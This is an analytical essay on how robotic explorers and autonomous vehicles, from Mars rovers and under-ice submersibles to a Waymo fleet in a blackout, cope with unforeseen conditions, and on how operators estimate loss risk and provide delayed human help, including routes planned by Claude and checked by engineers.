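Higher up, the ground had too few features. The rover measures its progress by comparing successive photographs, a method called *visual odometry*. This works 99.83% of the time, but it failed 34 times on one bland 75-metre stretch. That stretch was less than 0.2% of the distance driven by December 2025, yet it accounted for 42% of all the failures. At the average rate, 75 metres should have produced about 0.14 failures. A prediction for that stretch based on the overall success rate would have been far too optimistic, because all the failures there had the same cause.

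The first two drives across this stretch stopped with faults. For the third, the team turned off the usual protection and told the rover to continue as long as visual odometry worked at least once every 20 metres. The engineers chose this distance because the rover was designed to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also proved firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered when more features came into view.

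To intervene, the team had to understand why the safety rule existed, judge that the danger it guarded against was small on that ground, and replace it with a looser rule. A rover that could relax its own limits would have saved several sols here, but could also do serious damage if it relaxed the wrong one. Stopping was the safe choice for Perseverance because it could wait on the slope. Its companion helicopter, Ingenuity, could not stop and wait in flight, and it crashed over similarly featureless ground earlier that year.

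The team could not overcome some obstacles either. At Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, so 100 metres of wheel rotation would have moved the rover less than 6 metres. The scientists gave up on the rocks there and chose other targets.

Other stops had nothing to do with the terrain. After the climb up Summerland Trail, the steering motors repeatedly shut down on easy ground because engineers had changed the motor settings to prevent a different fault. On 24 March 2025, the drill slipped on a rock more uneven than the team's guidelines allowed. The operators knew the risk but accepted it because the scientists badly wanted the rock. Recovering from such a slip often takes one or more sols.

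Maimone and colleagues do not count the sols lost to each cause, so we cannot tell from their account how often novel conditions delayed the rover. But loose soil that looked firm and ground with too few visible features to navigate by each broke an assumption and delayed the rover without harming it.

### Limits that outlast their purpose

A cautious limit can also keep a capable system from being used at all. When Perseverance landed, its self-driving software was limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less. Engineers had based this limit on tests of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand, the worst case they had. The limit made little difference on the crater floor, but between 20 March and 24 May 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out self-driving, so the team had to direct every drive.

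JPL formed a group to adapt the software. The mission accepted 14 changes, 12 of them to self-driving, and combined them all in one software update. The rover started using the update in August 2025, about 15 months after the two months without self-driving ended. Some of the new features were still switched off then because engineers could not finish the driving tests. They had taken motors out of the full-size test rover on Earth for another experiment.

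A rover's value seems to explain some of this slowness. Curiosity received small software fixes every nine months on average in its first ten years, while Perseverance has received them about every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute the difference partly to greater caution, because Perseverance has to be working when a future lander comes to collect its samples.

Long drives are also limited because the rover gradually loses track of its position. Until recently, people had to correct this by comparing its pictures with maps made from orbit. On 2 February 2026, Perseverance made the correction itself after a 159-metre drive. The calculation would take hours on its main computers, so it ran on a phone-type processor that was originally used to communicate with Ingenuity. This chip has no protection against radiation, and at least 46 bits of its memory have become unreliable. The software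 avoids the known bad bits, repeats the calculation, and accepts a position only if two results nearly agree. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but not against a mistake in the map.

### Routes planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some reports greatly overstated this step. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, for instance, says the rover covered the distance "without human control".

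The AI model Claude planned the route on Earth, using pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path with *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this using the same kinds of data. Payload adds that Claude built the route from 10-metre segments, wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language and revised its work several times.

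Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them. They also made minor changes to the route, based on images that Claude had not seen. On Mars, the rover's existing software checked for hazards and chose the path between waypoints, as it does on most drives.

The demonstration showed that a general-purpose model could draft a route good enough for experts to approve with small corrections. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports the engineers' estimate that using the model will cut route-planning time in half. This forecast is based on two drives and published by the company that makes the model, but it is plausible because the task involves so much tedious plotting.

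Halving the planning time would most clearly benefit the staff. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill lost 25 people, and JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Faster planning would not halve the length of a mission, because the rover would still wait for its next plan, but it might reduce the number of constrained sols if the team could wait for later data and still finish in time. Those sols made up nearly a third of the first three science campaigns, so even a modest reduction could help more than faster driving.

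The two drives provide almost no evidence about unsupervised action. Two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78%, and even these successes included human corrections. Nothing happened during the drives that required Claude to notice a broken assumption and change the plan. If the wheels had begun to slip, as they did on Summerland Trail, the rover would have stopped and the engineers would have learned of it the next day.

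## Underwater vehicles: loss records and expert estimates of risk

An underwater vehicle that stops under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, will probably never come back, whereas a Mars rover that stops and waits is usually safe. Under the shelf, the vehicle cannot get a satellite position or send a radio message. In open water, a vehicle in trouble aborts its mission and rises to the surface, where a ship can collect it, but this is dangerous under a shelf because the vehicle will hit the ice.

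On 16 February 2005, the British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath 250 metres of Antarctic ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). Nobody could recover the wreck, so the board of inquiry had to estimate what had happened. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judges an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. The board thought the original fault most likely came from manufacture or assembly (52%) or from maintenance (25%). It gave external factors only 1%, which suggests that the ice did not cause the fault, but turned an ordinary fault into the loss of the vehicle.

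The board also criticised the engineers for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which operated the Autosubs, then developed one.

### From harmless faults to a chance of loss

An operator can measure a loss rate by counting losses only if it is willing to lose several vehicles. The Southampton method instead uses faults that the vehicle survived. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the method worked for Autosub3, a 6.7-metre, 3.6-tonne vehicle that succeeded Autosub2.

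Autosub3 had a fault about every 32 kilometres, or every 5.4 hours, in its early missions. For 63 of these faults, eight outside experts estimated the chance that the fault would have led to the loss of the vehicle in each of four environments. One fault was a loose line that jammed the propulsion motor, and the experts put the chance that it would have caused a loss under an ice shelf at more than 80%.

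| Environment | Average chance of loss per fault | Lowest expert's average | Highest expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Coastal water | 3% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 2% | 28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7% | 39% |

The same faults were on average 12 times as dangerous under an ice shelf as in open water. Risk under sea ice is harder to judge because rescue depends on the ice and the ship. According to *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, the experts had to assume that ice covered half the surface and that the ship could break through two metres of it. With older, denser ice or a weaker ship, the risk gets closer to that under an ice shelf.

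The experts' estimates differed widely, by a factor of more than 30 for open water. The open-water estimates can be roughly checked, because all 63 faults happened in open water and Autosub3 survived them. The group's average implies 1.4 expected losses, which is compatible with the zero observed. The most pessimistic expert's average implies 4.5, which would have given Autosub3 at most about a 1% chance of surviving all the faults if they were independent. The ice-shelf estimates mattered most, but no similar check was available for them.

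To turn the judgements into a risk for a whole mission, Brito and Griffiths adapted the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The chance of surviving to a distance *r* is the product, over all faults that occurred before *r*, of

1 − P/n

where *P* is the experts' chance that the fault would cause a loss, and *n* is the number of records that extend at least as far as the fault. Suppose that one of 40 records has a fault at 10 kilometres and *P* is 30%. The curve then drops by 0.75% at that distance. An actual loss would have lowered it by 2.5%, so the fault counts as three-tenths of a loss.

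On the optimistic curve for an ice shelf, the probability of survival falls to about 90% in the first 30 kilometres but by only about two more points over the next 70. A vehicle that has already covered 30 kilometres under the shelf therefore has about a 98% chance of covering the next 70. The curves for open water and sea ice have a similar shape with smaller drops.

This suggests the cheap precaution of running the vehicle near the ship first and sending it under the ice only if nothing goes wrong. This works even if the hazard doesn't fall during any single mission, because a trial run can catch defects such as a loose connector.

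### How risk limits decided a mission

In 2009, scientists wanted to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to find out how warm water was melting the glacier from below. The minimum programme was three 60-kilometre runs under the ice shelf, and the full programme added three 120-kilometre runs. Before the expedition, the centre's director set the maximum acceptable chance of losing the vehicle for each programme, using a process that accounts for the costs of buying, operating and replacing it.

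| Programme | Director's limit | Optimists' estimate | Pessimists' estimate | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

Every estimate was above the limit, so the expedition could not go ahead as planned. The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They also added the monitored distances in the last column. The estimates then met the director's limits, but the calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten short missions without a fault in trials that had not yet taken place.

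The choice of experts mattered at least as much as the repairs. Brito and Chang (2018) confirm in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* that the decision relied on the optimistic model. For an ice shelf, that model used the judgements of only two of the eight experts. The division between optimists and pessimists was also debatable, since one of the six "pessimists" had almost the same average as the lower of the two optimists.

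The water in front of the glacier turned out to be free of sea ice, and the first three runs went well. On the fourth, 55 kilometres in, collision avoidance failed and Autosub3 hit the ice, but it returned to open water with a damaged nose. The run also revealed a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed that the planners had assumed was fairly flat, and the scientists asked for two more missions to study it.

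Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. Brito and Griffiths added it to the model and fitted a smooth curve, in which the chance of surviving *r* kilometres is

exp(−(r/3055)^0.572)

They estimated a risk of loss of about 5% for each of the two missions and 9% for the two together, with 48 kilometres of monitoring and 100 kilometres under the ice per mission. The curve gives those figures only if the 48 kilometres are counted as part of the 100. What the vehicle did was closer to 48 kilometres near the ship followed by 100 under the ice, for which the risk is about 8% per mission and 15% for the two together. The director approved the missions, and both succeeded.

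An extra 6 percentage points might not have changed the decision, because the discovery was important. But a formal method is reliable only if its arithmetic is correct, and its precise figures can hide a mistake that a vaguer judgement would not contain.

### Gliders: months at sea, with frequent failures

Underwater gliders are small vehicles that move by changing their buoyancy, sinking and rising at about 1 kilometre per hour for up to several months. Operators supervise them with a delay, through a satellite link when they surface. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) covers 205 missions by 56 gliders from 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. None of the laboratories had developed the gliders, so these records are better evidence of ordinary use than a manufacturer's trials.

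Technical problems ended 63 missions early, and 10 gliders never came back. Over about 5,750 days at sea, this averaged one early end every three months and one loss every 19 months. A deep-diving glider had about a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission. Its chance of going 30 days without being lost was 97%, compared with 90% for a shallow-water glider, but both figures are very uncertain because there were so few losses.

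Leaks, battery or power failures and buoyancy pump faults accounted for 30 of the 63 missions that ended early. *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, an early analysis by Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, similarly reported that failures rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy and were mostly typical of complex marine equipment. Most of these failures would probably have happened even under a person's constant control, but somebody nearby could have recovered the vehicle. Five of the ten lost gliders were in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where an emergency recovery is seldom possible.

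After the first days of a mission, the gliders' failure rate was almost constant, so a longer trial run would not help much. The alternative is to send more gliders. If each has a probability *p* of failing during a mission, and *N* gliders work at once on each of *M* missions in a row, the chance that at least one is always working is

(1 − pᴺ)ᴹ

Brito and colleagues calculated that it would take ten deep-diving gliders to have a 95% chance of covering one place for 180 days without replacements. Four gliders at a time, replaced every 25 days, would have a 93% chance of covering it for 360 days, but this would require at least eight gliders and 14 exchanges. Even unreliable machines can therefore be left alone for half a year, but the operator has to choose between buying spares and paying for ships to make the exchanges.

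The formula assumes that gliders fail independently, but machines of one design can share a weakness. In 2001, only 20% of drifting ocean floats of one type could meet their target of four years at sea, partly because one damaged battery cell ruined the others in its pack. The manufacturer and research institutes eventually corrected the battery design, although they could not recover the failed floats to examine them.

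### The loss of Ran

In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's seven-metre vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson ice shelf in 27 days and made the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. In January 2024, Ran did not appear at its meeting point after the last planned dive of another Antarctic expedition. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

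The team had taken precautions. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how they began each series of dives outside the ice and near the seabed, and moved closer to the ice gradually. Ran had also completed over 40 missions under ice, sometimes out of contact for more than 24 hours, and a statement published by the National Oceanography Centre (2024) says this experience had given the team confidence. However, 40 missions without a loss are compatible with a 7% chance of loss on each mission. At that rate, a vehicle has about an even chance of surviving ten more.

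The project's leader, Anna Wåhlin, told Newsweek (*'Doomsday Glacier' Search Vehicle Disappears in Antarctica*) that her team would probably never know for sure what had happened. She has also said that she always knew the vehicle was likely to be lost, and preferred that to leaving it in a garage.

A foundation had paid SEK 38 million (roughly $4 million) for Ran, or a little under SEK 1 million for each of its missions under ice. Insurance covered part of the loss, and a large donation covered the insurer's deductions and the rise in prices since 2015. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, the replacement, Ran II, was due in the winter of 2026/2027, with better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. The researchers will have been without a vehicle of their own for about three years, and any measurements still on board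 Ran were lost.

The records are too short to give a precise loss rate for any of these vehicles:

| Vehicles | Missions | Losses | 95% upper bound on chance of loss per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-diving gliders, 2008–2012 | 128 | 8 | 11% |
| Shallow-water gliders, 2008–2012 | 77 | 2 | 8% |
| Ran, under ice | Over 40 | 1 | 11% |
| Nereid-UI, 2014–2016 | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Autosub3, under Pine Island Glacier | 6 | 0 | 39% |
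| Explorer, under Arctic ice | 6 | 0 | 39% |

The bounds are not a ranking, because a glider's mission can last months and the others lasted hours or days.

### Were the experts right?

Nereid-UI, an American vehicle that can work with or without a cable to its ship, provides the most direct comparison. Five experts assessed 113 possible failures in 2012, before the vehicle's first mission. The optimists' judgements implied a 55% chance of loss on a 20-hour journey under ice, and the pessimists' implied 91%. Brito and Chang converted these to 18% and 45% for five hours by assuming that the hourly risk of loss was constant.

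The vehicle then made 16 missions, 15 of them successful. The optimists' model had predicted about 13 successes and the pessimists' about nine, so the optimists were much closer. Brito and Chang concluded that the pessimists had been more accurate, but their test seems to be wrong. They compared the predictions with six successes instead of 15, having got the six by multiplying 16 by the probability of exactly 15 successes.

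Even the optimistic experts probably overestimated the risk. The unsuccessful mission was an abort caused by a software setting, and the vehicle was in use again a few months later, so there were no losses. The 16 missions lasted about 55 hours in total. Over that time, the optimists' hazard rate implies 2.2 losses, with an 11% chance of none, and the pessimists' implies 6.6, with about a one in 700 chance of none. However, several missions were only short tests of launch and recovery, so conditions were easier than those the experts were asked to imagine.

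Autosub3 also had fewer faults than expected, with two recorded in its first 540 kilometres at Pine Island compared with about 17 at its earlier rate. The team did not count a few minor problems, which explains some of the difference. Brito and Griffiths also point out that most of the earlier missions were deliberately severe tests, and that the engineers had been fixing the faults those tests revealed.

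The effect of such repairs on risk is also a matter of judgement. *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments* (Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) assesses missions under Arctic ice by the Explorer, a Canadian-built vehicle. Experts agreed on their estimates in discussion, instead of having separate answers averaged, and also estimated the chance that each repair had worked. A fault with a 20% chance of causing a loss counts as a 2% risk if its repair is 90% likely to have worked. Allowing for repairs in this way lowered the estimated risk of loss on the longest mission, 336 kilometres, by 24%.

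Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, checked 45 of these repairs against 20 later missions by the Explorer and an identical vehicle. Five of the faults came back. The experts had rated all five repairs as no more than 50% likely to work, and none of the 30 repairs they rated more highly failed, so they were good at telling sound repairs from doubtful ones. Unlike earlier work that Brito and Dawson cite, these results don't show experts overestimating the success of repairs. The ratings implied about 13 failures, more than the five observed, although some bad repairs may not have had time to fail.

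### Faults that are not on the list

After the experts had assessed the original list of 54 Explorer faults, 32 more occurred on one vehicle. At most nine of these were repeats, so at least 23 were new.

The survival curves are still useful if future faults are about as frequent and as dangerous as past ones, even if the same faults don't happen again. When engineers remove a repaired fault from the calculation, as they did for Autosub3, the estimated risk falls. But new faults may be replacing the repaired one, and the estimate will be too low unless the total number of faults per kilometre is also falling.

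A new environment creates a similar problem. Autosub3's faults all came from open water, so the experts could judge how bad a jammed motor would be under a glacier, but nobody asked them about hitting the glacier. That collision was the most dangerous event of the campaign, and it was added to the model only afterwards. An engineer could have imagined it beforehand, as the Nereid-UI experts did when they considered a vehicle stuck on the underside of the ice, but this method misses any hazard that nobody thinks of.

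The lists also consist almost entirely of faults on vehicles that returned. This gap is harder to fill, because the evidence about a loss is usually inside the missing vehicle. Brito and Dawson warn that a second vehicle sent after the first could be lost to the same fault. Ran may have been lost to an ordinary leak or to something no vehicle had encountered before, and its replacement will go under the ice without anyone knowing the cause.

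## Investigations of single missions that met unforeseen conditions

Spacecraft and driverless cars, unlike vehicles lost under ice, usually send data until they stop, so their operators can often work out which assumption failed. The operators' reports also give details that fault counts leave out, such as what the machine measured, what it did next, and whether anyone could have changed the outcome.

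### Navigation over sand and a crater rim

Ingenuity, the helicopter that accompanied the Perseverance rover to Mars, was the first aircraft to fly on another world. It navigated with a downward-facing camera. According to NASA, its software predicted where features such as rocks and ripples should appear in each picture, then used the errors in these predictions to correct its estimates of position, speed and tilt. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly ground and for up to five flights in 30 days. By January 2024, Ingenuity had made 71 flights in almost three years and had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

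On 18 January, Ingenuity made a short vertical hop to check its systems and photograph the area. It climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. Most likely, the resulting errors left the helicopter moving sideways too fast at touchdown, and it hit the slope of a ripple and tipped. The sudden movement overloaded the spinning rotor blades. All four snapped, and the helicopter never flew again.

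The descent took about 13 seconds, far less than a radio signal takes to reach Mars, so nobody could have helped. The team regained contact the next day, but the pictures showing the damage arrived six days after the flight.

People could have prevented the crash only before take-off, and an earlier flight had given them a warning. On 22 December, Ingenuity had flown over the widest stretch of smooth sand it had ever crossed, and NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* reports that the flight ended in a rough landing. But by January the helicopter was already among the ripples and could probably leave only by flying over more of them, so the safe choice may have been to stop flying altogether.

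By the rule of three, 71 flights without a loss give an upper bound of about 4% on the chance of losing the helicopter on the next flight, but this bound applies only to flights over similar ground. At least two of the last three flights ended badly, both over smooth sand.

The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander even though its sensor, unlike Ingenuity's camera, supplied the information that the software needed. On 26 April 2023, the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. As it crossed the rim of a crater, its laser rangefinder measured a sudden increase of about 3 kilometres in the lander's height above the ground. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, citing the company's briefing, that the reading was correct.

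ispace (2023) explains that the software compared each reading with the height it had estimated and rejected any reading that was too far off, as protection against a broken sensor. It rejected the rangefinder's reading at the crater rim and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued to sink slowly until its fuel ran out, and then apparently fell. On the Moon, a fall from 5 kilometres takes about 80 seconds and ends at about 460 kilometres per hour.

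A filter like this can be sensible on one route and disastrous on another. Suppose a faulty sensor produces a 3-kilometre jump on one landing in 100, and flying over a plain produces a real jump of that size on one landing in 10,000. A jump on that route is then about 99% likely to be a fault. On a route over a 3-kilometre cliff, a working sensor registers a real jump on every landing, so a jump is about 99% likely to be real. ispace moved the landing site after finishing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the way to the new site.

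The crater rim was therefore new to the software, although orbiters had mapped it years earlier. Anyone who checked the route could have found it, whereas nobody knew beforehand what the Martian soil or the rock at Roubion was like.

The Moon is close enough for controllers on Earth to help, since a signal takes little more than a second to reach it. But they would have had to notice the error while the lander still had fuel, and they would have needed a way to make the software accept the rangefinder again. ispace mentions neither. A better filter might also have saved the lander. After a lander passes over a real cliff, the readings keep changing smoothly as it descends. A sensor that fails at random is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the software could have rechecked the rangefinder after a few seconds.

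The company lost the lander and could not operate its customers' payloads on the surface. It identified the cause within a month and at that time still planned to launch its next two missions on schedule.

### Soil that would not grip and rock that crumbled

NASA's InSight lander carried a heat probe, nicknamed the mole, to measure the heat flowing out of Mars. The 40-centimetre probe was supposed to hammer itself at least 3 metres into the ground, pulling a tether with temperature sensors behind it. Each stroke also pushed the probe backwards, so it needed soil pressing against its sides to keep it from bouncing in place.

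The designers had assumed the soil would be loose sand, which would flow in around the probe. But *The InSight HP³ mole on Mars* (Spohn, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the soil had a crust about 20 centimetres thick. *InSight mission* (2024), by DLR, the German space agency that developed the probe, reports that the soil was also highly porous. Spohn compares it to florists' foam, in which a stem leaves a hole. A probe gets very little grip in a hole that stays open.

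The assumption was hard to check because no earlier mission had tried to burrow into Martian soil, NASA notes. However, the team had dropped a harder sand from its tests, according to Spohn and colleagues. Tests on that sand might not have reproduced the crust, but they would have covered a wider range of soils.

The lander could wait safely, so people had plenty of time to help. They spent almost two years sending new commands and trying new techniques to get the probe moving, and gave up on 9 January 2021. They could not give the probe a stronger hammer, and neither could more intelligent software on the lander. Such software would also have had no measurement of the probe's progress, because the depth sensor never engaged.

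The Perseverance team had better luck with the crumbly rock at Roubion, described at the start. NASA's *Assessing Perseverance’s First Sample Attempt* says that the drill's data showed no sign of a problem and looked much like data from successful tests on Earth, where engineers had drilled more than 100 cores from a range of rocks. None of those rocks had behaved quite like the one at Roubion. The tests therefore put the chance of such a failure at no more than about 3% per core, but only for rocks like those tested.

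The rover completed the sequence within one Martian day, as planned. It sealed and stored a tube without a core because the team had not made those steps depend on finding one. The team celebrated the successful storage before the volume measurement reached Earth.

For the next rock, the engineers added a stop after drilling. The rover would photograph the tube while it was still in the drill bit and wait for people to confirm that it contained a core before processing it. NASA reports that the engineers also planned to examine the rock more carefully beforehand and considered drilling at a flatter angle if the next attempt failed too. The stop keeps the rover from sealing another empty tube, but every core then depends on an exchange with Earth, and the drill is still just as likely to crush the rock.

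The team needed 12 days to confirm its diagnosis and plan the next attempt. At the illustrative $100 million a year used earlier, 12 days of operation cost about $3.3 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the rover found firmer rocks along a route the team had already planned to take.

### A power cut that stopped a fleet

Remote help becomes less reliable when many machines need it at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote helper to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked well in smaller power cuts. The precaution relied on power failures at traffic lights being rare enough for the helpers to keep up with the requests.

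On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

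The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. If every stop had happened at a dark junction, the rates would be about 23 stops and one retrieval per 100 crossings. The true rates must be lower, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

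A simple model explains how a fleet can cope for hours and then seize up. Suppose that there are *N* cars, that each moving car asks for help *a* times an hour, and that the helpers can answer *C* requests an hour. If the requests exceed what the helpers can handle, the number of cars standing in the queue settles at about

N − C/a

Waymo declined to disclose how many remote helpers it had per car, so the following figures are invented. They assume 800 cars and helpers who can answer 600 requests an hour.

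| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Very few | Short |
| 1 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 650 | 65 minutes |

Doubling the request rate from 0.5 to 1 increases the disruption from a minor inconvenience to 200 stationary cars, even though the helpers work as fast as they can throughout. A good record in small power cuts is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a large one.

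The earlier rule for when a machine should stop and ask for help assumed that a stop always causes the same amount of disruption. In a fleet, each request also lengthens the wait for other cars, so stops cause more disruption when most of the cars need help. Each request may have been reasonable on its own. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars also blocked one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote for Stanford CIS that operators might have to free some cars before others could move, which is difficult if their system treats every car as independent.

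The delays also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its staff were also too busy to record every incident, so the count is probably too low.

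Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which lets staff react sooner. It has also added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Marking the area lowers *a*, which in the model can remove the queue. Neither change would help much if a disaster also cut the cars' communications. SFMTA wants companies to also plan for earthquakes and widespread communication failures.

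### Two years to prepare for boulders

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission shows how people can help a spacecraft when they have time and it can use their help. The spacecraft arrived at the asteroid Bennu in December 2018 to collect a sample. Astronomers had measured from Earth how quickly Bennu's surface warmed and cooled, and the result suggested large areas of fine material, like a beach. Engineers built a collector for pieces up to about 2 centimetres across and planned to use a laser altimeter to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point (Burns and Lauretta, 2025, *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*).

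The first close observations of the asteroid Bennu revealed boulders all over its surface. *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, gives the largest safe areas a radius of at most 8 metres, while Burns and Lauretta give 4 metres. Even a site with an 8-metre radius has a tenth of the planned area.

The laser altimeter had a problem similar to the one that later caused ispace's filter to fail. Its readings would have jumped as the spacecraft passed over large boulders, with unpredictable effects on the descent. The Bennu team found this out before the attempt and switched to software that compares camera images with a catalogue of known surface features, and so measures sideways position as well as height. Engineers had added this software during development as a backup because the laser's delivery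 was running late, not because they expected boulders, so the mission was lucky to have it.

The team also replaced cautious pre-launch assumptions with measurements of the spacecraft's performance in flight. Together, the changes cut the predicted three-standard-deviation landing error from 17–20 metres to 5.7–8.1 metres. If errors are equally likely in every direction, the chance of landing within 8 metres of the target rises from 51–63% to about 99%.

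The spacecraft still had to make the final decision by itself. Engineers sent it a map of dangerous spots and new software that estimated, 5 metres above the surface, whether the spacecraft was about to touch one. If the risk was too high, it would back away. Burns and Lauretta put the chance of such an abort at less than 8% for the Nightingale site. Another site, Osprey, had a much lower chance but less fine material to collect. The advisers disagreed about which to choose, and the mission's leaders picked Nightingale.

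The spacecraft touched down on 20 October 2020, nearly two years after it arrived. It spent much of that time on mapping that the mission would have done anyway. Its capsule brought 121.6 grams of sample back to Earth in September 2023, about twice the 60 grams required. Human help was slow to arrive, but the team provided it as software and data that the spacecraft could use without waiting for Earth.

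### Missing information and late help

| Case | Information available to the machine | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | Too few features to estimate its speed | No time during the descent | Helicopter never flew again |
| ispace lander | A correct height, which the software rejected | None reported | Lander lost |
| InSight heat probe | No depth measurement | Almost two years of attempts | Probe never reached its target depth |
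| Perseverance's first core | Normal drilling data, then a reading of an empty tube | 12 days of diagnosis and planning | Core from another rock |
| Waymo's cars | Most dark lights recognised correctly | Slow because of too many requests | Traffic jams and at least 63 retrievals |
| OSIRIS-REx | A laser altimeter unsuited to the boulders | Nearly two years at the asteroid | Sample returned to Earth |

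Only the ispace lander clearly had the measurement it needed and misinterpreted it. A better reasoning system might avoid this kind of mistake, for example by checking the jump against a map of the crater. Perseverance correctly measured that the tube was empty but had no instruction to act on the measurement, which is more a gap in the plan than a misreading. The Waymo cars mostly recognised the dark lights, and some of them may have requested help they didn't need. Ingenuity and the heat probe needed better sensors or different hardware, and better software could have done little for either once it was in trouble.

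In the experiments with robot arms, even the best models failed when the cause was hidden, but a model that learned the cause could usually finish the task. The heat probe was different, because knowing that the soil had a crust did not get it any deeper. An experiment that changes only solvable tasks leaves out this kind of failure.

Delayed human help rescued two of the six, OSIRIS-REx and Perseverance's sampling. Both machines could wait safely and had another way to reach their goals: OSIRIS-REx had a second navigation system, and Perseverance could sample a different rock. The InSight team had about as much time as the OSIRIS-REx team but no second probe. Designers who expect surprises should therefore value spare capabilities as well as time. Delayed help was too slow for Ingenuity in its last seconds and for the San Francisco fleet, which needed answers in minutes.

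### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

A case becomes well known because something surprising happened, usually a failure. Suppose that machines meet 100 unforeseen conditions and cope with 95 of them. If operators publish reports on all five failures but on only one in 20 successes, readers will see about five of each and might conclude that machines fail half the time, when the true figure is 5%.

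These cases include some quiet successes. The more than 7,000 crossings of dark junctions attracted much less attention than the jams, and Perseverance later filled many more tubes. Ingenuity had flown far more than its planned five flights, probably over much ground that its designers had not considered. The opposite bias is also possible, because a machine can meet an unforeseen condition and lose some time or data without anyone noticing, so that no investigation follows.

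Causes also look clearer after a failure. The rough landing in December now looks like an obvious warning, but a team that stopped flying after every rough landing might have given up many useful flights. ispace's change of landing site also stands out now, because investigators naturally concentrate on the change that preceded the crash, although engineers make many changes during a project. To judge whether anyone should have foreseen the crash, investigators would need to compare that change with the ones that did no harm.

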